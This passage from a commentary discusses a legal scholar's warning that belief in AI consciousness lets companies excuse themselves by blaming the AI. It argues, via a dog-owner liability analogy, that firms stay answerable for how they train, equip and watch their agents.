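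In the bdnews24 article, Andrzej Porębski, who studies AI and the law at Jagiellonian University in Poland, warns that belief in AI consciousness will encourage companies to make excuses such as "It's not us, it's the AI". Fitch's view rules out this excuse, since he thinks that any intelligence in an AI system comes solely from its creators. But the excuse is a bad one even if he is wrong about that. He grants that dogs have intrinsic intentionality, yet a dog's owner may still have to pay when it bites someone, and the court does not have to establish what the dog was thinking. Similarly, a company decides how to train an agent, what to give it access to and how closely to watch it, and it can be answerable for those decisions whether or not the agent has thoughts of its own.
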